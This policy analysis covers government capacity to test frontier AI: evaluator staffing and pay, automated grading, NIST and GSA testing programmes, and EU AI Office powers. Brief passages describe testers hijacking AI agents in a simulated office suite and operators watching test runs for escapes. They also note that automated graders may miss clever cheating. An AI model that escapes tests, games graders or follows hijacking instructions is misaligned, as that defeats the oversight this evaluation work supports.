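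Other agencies could buy tests from the centre under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. IFP treats this as a stopgap, but it could be more valuable than that for routine assurance, because an agency that pays for a test usually has a decision to make based on the result.

The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to take money from industry and philanthropists for fellowships and partnerships. If AI developers donated, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models. The foundation would need strict rules on who may donate and what the money may fund.

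IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does, and uses this figure to show that its own request for $84 million is modest. At $1.30 to the pound, $850 million is about ten times UK AISI's budget. But US federal spending is only around four times total British public spending, so the figure looks more than double what it should be, unless IFP counted only part of the British budget. The case for $84 million doesn't depend on this comparison.

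### A few hundred people worldwide

Funding would be of limited use if the centre couldn't find enough evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full-time. They based this on public information from the main organisations rather than a survey, and found roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. Those three add up to about 136 to 170. The rest would have to come from the US centre, for which they gave no headcount, and some smaller groups.

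If the true number was 300, the equipped centre's 148 specialists would be about half of the world's supply. Recruiting mainly from existing testers would damage METR, Apollo and UK AISI without adding much testing overall. But the estimate is nearly a year old and covers only people who already do this work at independent organisations. It leaves out developers' own testing teams, university researchers, and ordinary security testers, whose profession is much larger and older. Brundage and colleagues see universities as especially promising, because many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers already have the technical skills and could use the income.

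#### The mix of skills

The work needs people from several professions. In the hypothetical water-pump test, a machine-learning engineer connects the model to its tools and gets the best performance out of it, and a security specialist judges whether a reported flaw is real. A statistician works out how many runs are needed and how uncertain the result is. An operator keeps the test machines running, watches for escapes and makes sure the logs are complete. A test of biological risk would need a biologist instead of the security specialist.

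The US centre looks for much the same range of people. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, lists software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, and measurement specialists, but omits test operations. NIST also advertised for an evaluator on the centre's Frontier Assessment team who would develop and run evaluations, maintain the software, study trends in AI and brief officials. Combining these duties in one job suits a small research group. A routine service needs some people who only run tests, partly because it can train them faster. A competent security tester could probably learn to run a written test in months, whereas designing a new one takes much more experience.

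### Pay, clearances and hiring rules

In December 2025 the US centre advertised for an evaluation scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. IFP's midpoint salary is therefore the top of that range. At the middle of the range, IFP's 148 specialists would cost about $42 million instead of $52 million, but the centre would have even more trouble competing with AI companies for staff. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more than $195,200, which NIST can pay through special categories of scientific post.

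UK AISI competes by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated advertisement for a post at the institute, gives total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, an allowance of £76,230 more than doubles the base salary of £68,770. At the bottom level, the base salary is £35,720. Without the allowance, junior researchers would earn less than the £45,505 to £51,465 that The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised in June 2026 for a research post on a two-year contract.

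The allowance brings British pay close to American government pay. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is $188,500. NIST also takes on associate researchers, who work with its staff for a year at a time but are not federal employees. Two undated notices for associates to work on generative AI offered $62,000 and $80,000, which might attract a recent graduate but not an experienced engineer.

The US and UK governments exclude different people. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* makes US citizenship a condition of employment at the centre and requires staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes many foreign researchers who already live in the United States. UK AISI often encourages technical applicants of any nationality, but many posts need a security clearance. According to AISI, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence,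 and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement for a chemistry and biology post made continued employment conditional on obtaining and keeping Developed Vetting. Biologists who also understand AI are already scarce, and a ten-year residence rule leaves very few of them eligible.

US government hiring rules have become more flexible in some ways. Because of a "severe shortage" of candidates, NIST advertised the Frontier Assessment post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates. Applicants had to qualify through experience, paid or unpaid, and a degree alone was not enough. But the job was less secure than most government posts. NIST could require a one-year trial, after which employment would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person served the public interest. NIST could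 extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition.

For now, the shortage of posts may matter more than the shortage of evaluators. On 30 September 2026, the NIST careers page listed six teams (agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships), none of which was hiring. NIST gave no explanation, but a centre with a two-year loan and no settled budget for the new fiscal year would have good reason to delay hiring.

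#### What federal job listings show

The US government has never hired many AI specialists of any kind. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which a little over 1,600 (just under 3 per cent) mentioned AI skills. AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 per cent of technical listings. About a third of the AI listings used faster hiring procedures, compared with 17 per cent of other technical listings.

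Hiring then fell, and between the start of 2025 and April 2026 the government posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. An equipped centre alone would need nearly that many specialists. Cuts to the federal workforce probably made the problem worse, because recently hired staff are still on probation and easier to dismiss. At least a quarter of all the AI listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people who filled those jobs were still on probation when the cuts began. Brookings could not determine how many of them left.

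Listings are an imperfect measure, since one listing can fill several posts and another may attract nobody. Most of these jobs also involved building or managing AI, not testing it. Still, the listings suggest that a new testing centre couldn't simply transfer staff in from other agencies.

### Secondments, fellowships and training

The government already has several schemes that resemble Kratsios's "tours of duty", including the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Tech Force, which recruits people for two years. People can also join the centre through the National Research Council's associateships at NIST, which take applications in February and August, although only the centre's applied systems team takes part. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers.

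Short terms create a lot of turnover. The centre would have to replace 74 of its 148 specialists every year if they all stayed for two years, or 37 if they stayed for four. Someone who needs three months to learn the methods spends an eighth of a two-year term on training. Brookings accepts that fixed-term schemes are useful but thinks they work best alongside long-term staff. It would make sense for a testing service to employ operators and quality reviewers permanently and bring in researchers for limited periods to design new tests.

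Training more evaluators would help every organisation that competes to hire them. Brundage and colleagues recommend formal courses and learning on the job in teams from several organisations. They also recommend an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in subjects such as cyber or biological security. People without a qualification could still do limited technical work on an audit as a way to learn. The question of how to certify staff also applies to private testing firms.

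A course can produce confident people with little judgement. An examination can test whether trainees know what a confidence interval is, but less easily whether they would notice a stray answer file in their fifth hour of reading transcripts. Supervised work on real tests would be a better final stage, but only organisations with access to models can offer it. Taking trainees should therefore be part of a government institute's job, even though it slows experienced staff at first.

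### Higher pay, contractors and shared staff

Higher pay is the simplest remedy, and it is fairly affordable. Raising IFP's average salary by half would add $97,600 per person, or about $14 million a year for 148 specialists before overheads, which is about 17 per cent of the $84 million. UK AISI's experience suggests that a government doesn't have to match the companies' salaries, because some people will accept less money for important work and early access to models. But higher pay can't fully make up for instability like the US centre's in 2026, because an engineer considering a large pay cut would want to know that the job will still exist in a year.

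Contractors are useful for work that the centre can specify in detail, such as hosting an open-weight model or building a simulated company network. IFP sets aside about $7 million for contracts and grants. Contractors add less to the central work of designing tests and interpreting results, because specialist firms recruit from the same small pool of people as the centre. Governments also need enough in-house expertise to notice when a contractor has done poor work. Agencies already depend heavily on outside firms for AI. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72 per cent of the fully deployed federal AI applications for which agencies disclosed an origin.

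Sharing staff between agencies works well for rare expertise. IFP expects the centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the energy and homeland security departments, so it would need to employ fewer specialists. Staff in those departments may already have the necessary clearances. The centre could also borrow staff on temporary assignments, sometimes at no charge. But the lending agency can recall them, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the centre needs them too. IFP concludes that such arrangements would not be enough even for a limited centre.

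### Automating the evaluators' work

Automation could do more than any of these measures to relieve the shortage of evaluators, because they spend so much of their time on work that software can do. Inspect already starts runs and collects the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever possible, particularly the continuous checks that detect when a developer has changed a model. People could not repeat those checks by hand every day for dozens of models. The paper mentions stampr-AI, an early attempt to recognise such changes from the model's replies.

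Automating transcript reading is the largest opportunity to save evaluators' time. If a person needed half an hour for each of the 400 attempts in the hacking test that Dubois and colleagues describe, reading them all would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. If a second model sorted all 400 and a person checked one in ten, the person's reading would take 20 hours. At the 99 per cent agreement rate from that test, there would be about four disagreements across the 400 attempts.

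Four mistakes hardly matter when measuring how often a model refuses, but in a test with twelve runs, even one false success changes the result. The agreement rate also comes from one task on one kind of transcript, and a model that is good at spotting refusals may be poor at spotting clever cheating. Testers would have to compare the grader with a human again for each new kind of test. They should also avoid a grader from the same developer as the model under test, since related models may make the same mistakes.

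AI models could also help build tests, for example by writing the sixty water-pump programs or filling a simulated company with plausible documents. This would save labour in the largest of IFP's four streams. But a tester who uses a developer's model to write the questions reveals them to that developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the tester's consent. Running an open-weight model on the institute's own computers would avoid the problem, but the model would be somewhat less helpful.

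If automation halved the 39 posts for monitoring and running tests, it would save about $9 million a year, including overheads, contracts and computing, or just over a tenth of the $84 million. Halving the 70 posts for building tests and standards as well would save another $16 million. This second saving is much less certain, because the hardest part of that work is deciding what a test should measure and checking that it does. The service would also need more engineers to maintain the automated system and experienced people to check it. Automation seems more likely to let 148 specialists keep up with more models than to let 75 specialists do the present work.

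A person should still decide what counts as success, examine the runs that determine the result, and sign the report. An official who relies on a finding needs someone to question about it, and software can't be accountable for a mistake.

### Evaluators who come from the companies

The people best qualified to test frontier models, such as Burns and Christiano, have often worked at the companies that make them. Former employees know where the safeguards are likely to be weak and which questions a company would prefer not to answer. They may also own shares in the company, have friends there, or hope to return.

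Share ownership is the most concrete of these conflicts. Brundage and colleagues say that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They recommend that lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else involved should disclose theirs. But former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

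The US centre's evaluators had to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. US ethics law also generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. These rules let the agency find conflicts of interest, but outsiders can't check for them because the disclosures are confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. In a small team, the rules can also exclude someone with essential expertise. If the only biologist holds shares in the developer, the centre has to find another or postpone the test.

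Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a company and its auditor, conflict with tours of duty. With a one-year wait in each direction, an engineer would give up four years at an AI company for two years of public service, and few would agree to that. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads. A government institute could adopt the same rule for its staff, so that a former OpenAI engineer could work freely on Anthropic's or Google's models and only advise on OpenAI's. Some conflict of interest would remain, because a bad result for a rival might benefit the engineer's old employer. The rule also requires, for each developer, at least one qualified leader with no ties to that developer, which is hard to guarantee in a field of a few hundred people.

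## Testing the AI that US agencies buy

A federal agency that buys an AI assistant for its benefits staff needs to know whether the assistant gets claims right and will still do so after the supplier's next update. It rarely needs to know whether the model could break into a company network. Ho and colleagues note that US agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the number in 2023, and labelled over a tenth of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

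In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced those labels with a single category, high-impact AI. Before deploying such a system, an agency has to test it in conditions that resemble real use and write down the expected benefits and risks. An independent reviewer inside the agency checks that assessment, and the agency monitors the system after deployment. The rules are fairly demanding, but many agencies lack the people to carry them out.

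### What USAi's customers get

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models. The launch announcement described an "AI Evaluation Suite" that lets agencies measure performance and compare the strengths and limits of different systems.

On 18 March 2026, GSA and the US centre announced an agreement to improve testing of the AI that agencies buy. According to GSA, the centre would supply software and advice for evaluating advanced models, help choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and support hands-on tests in real federal work. Other agencies would get guidelines and checklists for judging whether tools suit their own missions. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also lists tools for measuring how a system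 performs after deployment.

The centre already had software worth sharing. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) described a replica of Google's office programs, filled with thousands of invented documents, in which testers try to hijack an AI agent. Another of its systems creates new attacks from the most successful earlier ones and records how much effort it takes to defeat each model. An agency about to give an assistant access to its email would learn more from such tests than from a fixed list of known attacks, which tends to make models look safer than they are.

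It is harder to tell how much of this has reached agencies. Neither announcement set a date for the guidelines or checklists. NIST has since published testing guides, but for evaluators in general rather than for USAi's customers. On 27 October Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, told a webinar that GSA handles the "boring work" of acquisition and testing so that agencies can start using AI quickly. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that he is also working on reference designs and standard performance data, but it mentions no checklist from NIST, which is weak evidence that none exists. Still, an agency would reasonably ask to see one before paying. Agencies have had to pay since September, and *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports a platform fee plus the cost of use.

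Palmer argues for a shared service because agencies run separate pilots and keep solving the same problems in different ways. He is surely right about security checks and common office tasks, which GSA can test once for all agencies. But GSA can't find out centrally whether an assistant misreads disability claims, because that depends on the claims, the staff and the rules they apply.

### A contract that allows testing

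GSA has also written testing into its contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it earlier. The government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. In this respect, American purchasing officers are better placed than UK AISI, which has no right to test and no power to act on a bad result, but their powers cover only the government's own use of the product.

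The clause is weaker on updates. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers worse or less truthful. The contractor judges whether a change qualifies, and it can't report a decline it hasn't measured. It might never report an update that improves the model on average but makes it worse at one agency's task.

An agency could catch many such declines itself. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and staff check 200 fresh cases a week, they should find about 10 errors. If they investigate whenever they find 17 or more, they will raise a false alarm about one week in forty, and they will catch a fall to 90 per cent accuracy about four times in five in the first week. Anyone who knows what a correct answer looks like and has time to check can do this, without being a specialist in frontier AI.

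### NIST's tests on hidden data

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs models on data their developers have never seen. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory manages the programme, separately from the US centre. Withholding the data keeps the answers out of training sets and allows tests on material that its owner could not publish, such as real case files.

Two kinds of participant supply the programme. Data providers bring an original dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers bring a model, and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which combine text and images:

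| Subject | Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Recognise the state of a quantum device from a plot | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Judge genetic variants from an image of part of the genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognise public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

NIST's quantum test measures how closely a model matches an expert's reading of quantum-dot plots. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and researchers tune them by adjusting voltages and studying the resulting plots. The model receives a patch of one plot and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. NIST calculates the mean squared error between these probabilities and an expert's label, so a lower score is better. In NIST's *AITE Test Results*, an example model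 scored 0.27, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.30.

An official would need the detailed test plan to judge whether 0.27 is a good score, because that depends on whether NIST averages or adds the squared errors for the three probabilities. If the expert assigns each patch wholly to one state, a program that always answered "one third each" would score 0.22 with averaging, which is better than the example model. With adding, the same program would score 0.67, which is much worse than the example model.

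To take part, a developer contacts NIST, accepts a participation agreement and the test rules, and submits a model that works with NIST's software interface. NIST takes models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows (NIST, 2026), then posts the scores publicly under each model's name. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

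Participation is voluntary and the results are public, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. Hidden data can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submitted 20 equally good versions of a model and advertised the best, luck alone could improve its quantum score by up to about 0.03, or less if the versions made the same mistakes. Limiting submissions would help.

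The programme is still a prototype. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and its initial phase will accept only a "very limited number" of additions. NIST eventually wants hundreds of fully automated tests, secure enough to handle agencies' operational data. A benefits office could then compare products using its own benefit claims. None of the three current tests would help it choose, and NIST warns against expecting similar scores on other tasks.

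### From practice to written method

NIST usually turns practice into a written method by publishing a draft, inviting comments and revising it. For AI standards, it has also tried "zero drafts", in which it publishes an outline for comment, writes a full text and passes that to the private bodies that set standards. One of the first two outlines covers testing and evaluation.

The draft guide on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. It is meant to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. Two companion documents cover statistical models for evaluations and monitoring after deployment. Purchasing agencies most need the monitoring document, but NIST describes it as a collection of current practices and challenges from workshops and published research, so it is closer to a survey of the problem than a procedure.

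The guides' intended audience is also somewhat unclear. Trump's AI Action Plan told NIST to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations. NIST's March presentation quotes that instruction but states NIST's goal as guidelines "for frontier developers" and advances in measurement science. A claims office with no data scientist needs a much shorter guide.

#### Measuring whether AI helps a person

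Most agencies buy AI for people to use, but automated benchmarks test a model by itself. NIST's November 2026 draft is more relevant to these agencies because it covers uplift, the difference AI makes to a person's work.

A trial in Colorado shows the value of a control group. Stanford researchers worked with the state and federal labour departments to test a generative AI assistant that helped staff establish the facts in benefits cases. Reviewers liked it, and the results improved on the office's historical record. But the assistant saved no time compared with a control group that worked without it over the same period, and saving time was the benefit the researchers had set out to find. An office that relied on user feedback and past figures would have bought the assistant in the mistaken belief that it saved time. The assistant may have made different reviewers' work more consistent,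 which could be worth paying for but would need a separate test.

Suppose another benefits office wants to run such a trial. Before starting, it decides what counts as success, such as saving four minutes on a claim that normally takes forty, with no loss of accuracy. It assigns claims at random to staff with or without the assistant, because staff who could choose would probably use it on the easy ones. It has the decisions checked by someone who doesn't know which group each claim came from. It keeps the same model version throughout the trial.

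The number of claims depends on how much they vary. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the time per claim and *δ* is the saving the office wants to detect, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

claims for an 80 per cent chance of finding a real saving of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a standard deviation of twenty minutes and a saving of four, that comes to 392 per group, or 784 altogether. At forty minutes each they take about 520 hours, but the staff would have processed those claims anyway. The extra cost lies mainly in checking the decisions. If the office assigns whole teams to one group or the other, it will need more claims, because those that one person handles tend to resemble each other.

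NIST's earlier pilot on AI risks, which stalled after one round, gives a reason not to rely on asking users how well the tool works, even though that would be cheaper. For one application, ordinary users rated the risk that it wasn't working properly at 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it at 3.58. For another, the experts rated the risk at 3.52, higher than the 2.24 given by the people attacking it.

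### Benchmarks for the Defense Department

Testing is already part of the Defense Department's culture, but the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. The memo builds mainly on a pilot that the department began with Scale AI in February 2024 to develop a way of evaluating models for military use. Scale was also developing AI products for the commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril. That work gave Scale a clear interest in how the department tests AI, and the memo sensibly proposes that the department take over the lead.

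Under the proposal, the department's digital and AI office would run benchmarks before it awards a contract, and suppliers would have to take part. A team inside that office would attack the products, using classified knowledge that outside firms don't have. The office would store the results centrally and test the products again after purchase, with tasks drawn from real missions, such as identifying objects in satellite images or working while an enemy tampers with the data.

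The federation also wants tests of people and AI together, which can reveal problems that a benchmark of the AI alone would not show. In a programme to develop AI for air combat, for example, test pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

The memo acknowledges, however, that nobody has agreed how often "continuous" testing should be repeated for a deployed model, and it leaves the department to study the question. The federation asks for only $10 million on top of an existing $10 million for testing and research. At IFP's cost of about $350,000 per specialist, the increase would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for simulators or computing. The memo also warns that benchmarking a model like GPT-3 can cost millions. That seems much too high for the tests alone, since a full run of UK AISI's large set of 107 tasks costs about $23,000, but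 realistic military simulations could well cost millions to build.

Meanwhile the department has cut the staff who check its testing independently. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The federation's plan would put the new benchmarks in an office that also helps buy AI, which makes an outside check more important.

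### Should evaluation be a continuing legal duty?

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies already have most of the legal authority they need to evaluate AI. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires them to set goals, measure progress and compare results with a baseline. The Evidence Act requires them to list the important questions about their programmes and plan studies to answer them. Procurement rules let them demand prototypes, test what they buy and require continuing quality checks from suppliers. Ho and colleagues propose matching the effort to the risk, with regular performance measures for every AI project, quality checks at the supplier's expense for products in use, and pilots or randomised trials for the systems that matter most.

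The article's own evidence shows that a legal duty can achieve little. US Customs and Border Protection has a system that picks out travellers and cargo for inspection. In one official business case, the agency reported that the system beat its target on every measure, including hours of operation, number of inspections and the value of drugs seized. None of the measures covered accuracy or how often the system flagged innocent people. The agency's parent department, Homeland Security, reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. The business case and the plan may both satisfy the law, because it lets an agency choose what to measure.

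Ho and colleagues also ask for independent evaluators, dedicated funding, and a ban on contracts that forbid testing. A law school with its own experts on AI governance nearly signed such a contract, a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences, which no longer exists, was the kind of shared unit they recommend. Starting in 2015, it completed more than 120 evaluations across government.

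The usual objection is that evaluation slows adoption. Palmer made a version of it in October when he said that rapid progress in AI can make a lengthy trial pointless. Ho and colleagues accept that evaluation can become procedure for its own sake, but they expect it to make suppliers compete on demonstrated performance instead of marketing, and to help useful tools spread faster because buyers will know what works. The Colorado trial supports only part of this prediction, by showing that a test can stop an office from paying for time savings that a tool doesn't deliver.

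Palmer's point is strongest against a long trial of one model, since the supplier may replace the model before the results arrive. It is weaker against a trial of how well AI helps with a job, such as whether reviewers decide claims faster when an assistant drafts questions for them. That question is likely to remain useful through several models, and after each replacement the office can check 200 cases instead of repeating the whole trial. AI agents are harder to test this way because they act across several systems and their errors can build up. Ho and colleagues reply that an agency should then test the whole workflow, including whether the agent hands difficult cases to a person and recovers from its mistakes.

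A continuing duty therefore seems worthwhile for high-impact systems, provided it is more specific than existing laws. Congress could require agencies to report each system's error rate, have someone outside the programme check it, and reserve part of the programme's budget for this work. GSA can withdraw its contract clause until it completes a formal rule, so the clause is no more secure than the White House memos.

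## The EU AI Office: legal power to test, with much of the work contracted out

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to an advanced AI model, test it or appoint experts to test it, and fine a developer that refuses. British MPs found that the UK lacks a similar right of access, and UK AISI and the US centre still depend on voluntary agreements. By early December, the Commission had not announced any test under its new power. The AI Office, which would run such a test, has only a few dozen safety staff and has hired contractors to build many of its tests.

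### Rules for the most advanced models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. As adopted, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can add other models based on their test results, their number of users or the tools they can operate.

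A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is building such a model, then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of the developers concerned have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply and gives outside evaluators a role in testing.

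No model has to pass a Commission test before it goes on sale. Developers test their models themselves or hire others to test them, and the AI Office checks what they report.

### What Article 92 allows

Article 92 of the Act lets the office test models itself on two grounds (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may check whether a developer is complying, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from its scientific panel. The words "in particular" mean that it doesn't have to wait for an alert. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit.

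Both grounds are better suited to investigating one model than to checking all of them regularly. The office could probably use the second ground to test every major release for systemic risk routinely, but each request for access would still have to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the software connection that customers use, and to source code. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also demand the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to change the system's state during a test, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can specify a minimum speed so that a slow connection doesn't ruin the test. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers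 do, which helps keep test questions private.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a developer that refuses access at 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies to breaking the Act's other rules on models. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

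A rich company might accept a fine rather than share its weights, but the Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. So the EU has an answer to Chakrabarti's question about who could block a dangerous system, but an urgent order requires a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission would therefore find it harder to issue one against a developer that had complied with the Act but still built a dangerous system.

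These powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to Article 92. The detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

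### The staff behind the power

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The rest of the office works on other things, such as promoting AI research and industry.

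If the safety unit divided its staff evenly among biological and chemical threats, cyber attacks, loss of control, and manipulation, each subject would have about ten people, including managers. A team that size can supervise a test but would struggle to build new ones at the same time.

The Commission plans to hire about 40 more people for the two units during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) makes the hiring subject to the 2027 budget and offers one-year contracts, extendable to six years at most. Candidates must be EU citizens. One of the four job profiles is for technology specialists, and the others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The operations staff would track deadlines and correspondence rather than run test machines. The Commission has not said how it will divide the 40 posts, so the number of new testers could be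 small.

Earlier recruitment was slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, describes a hiring process that took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. Salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 with very little tax, good pay for a university but far below what AI companies offer. At least two of the office's staff left for UK AISI that year. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who helps with model testing, closed in December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months later.

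The office also started with less money than its British counterpart. Its initial funding was €46.5 million, according to Transformer, less than half of the British team's £100 million.

### Sixty outside experts

The scientific panel is meant to supply expertise that the office lacks. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members, who serve two-year terms, on 1 June 2026. The panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns the office about systemic risks, advises it on classifying and evaluating models, and helps national authorities.

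The panel's rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), are meant to balance expertise with geography. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission also aims for one to three members from each of these 30 countries, and the minimum of one each could decide half the seats by nationality. But up to 12 members can come from elsewhere, which the citizenship rule for staff doesn't allow.

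Panel members must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who prepares an alert on their own initiative therefore appears to do so unpaid. This is an odd incentive, because alerts are the panel's most distinctive contribution.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, has a smaller role. It shares the work of the panel's secretariat with the AI Office and is studying how to decide which models pose systemic risk.

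### Buying tests for €9 million

In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help it assess models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of the tender at €9,080,000 and describes six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider social harms. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

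AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a reprint of the tender notice, lists the contractors' main tasks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm and what test result should cause concern. They then build new tests that only the Commission will hold.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. The group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The Commission is therefore paying outsiders to test models as well as to design the tests. SecureBio, a member of the group, will develop the biological tests and previously won a contract for similar work from the US centre (SecureBio, 2026). That could make European and American results easier to compare, but a mistake in SecureBio's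 methods could mislead both governments.

The budget is small for work of this kind. At IFP's cost of about $350,000 a year per specialist and $1.15 to the euro, the whole tender would pay one specialist for about 30 years, or five years per lot. If the Commission's cyber tests stop being useful as quickly as UK AISI's Zero Energy range did, it will have to buy replacements much sooner than in a normal procurement cycle.

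### An evaluation from alert to decision

Suppose that in February 2027 a virologist on the panel notices that a new model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. She drafts an alert, which must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and her reasons. If the panel wants the developer's test results, the member leading the task needs the support of 20 of the 60 members before asking the AI Office to obtain them. Issuing the alert takes 31 votes, a majority of all members.

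The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. A biologist in the safety unit has to judge whether the model's advice goes beyond what a textbook offers. Virkkunen's reply to Parliament singled out cybersecurity among the unit's skills, so biologists may be the first staff the office runs short of. The office can gain time by asking the panel for more information, because the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.

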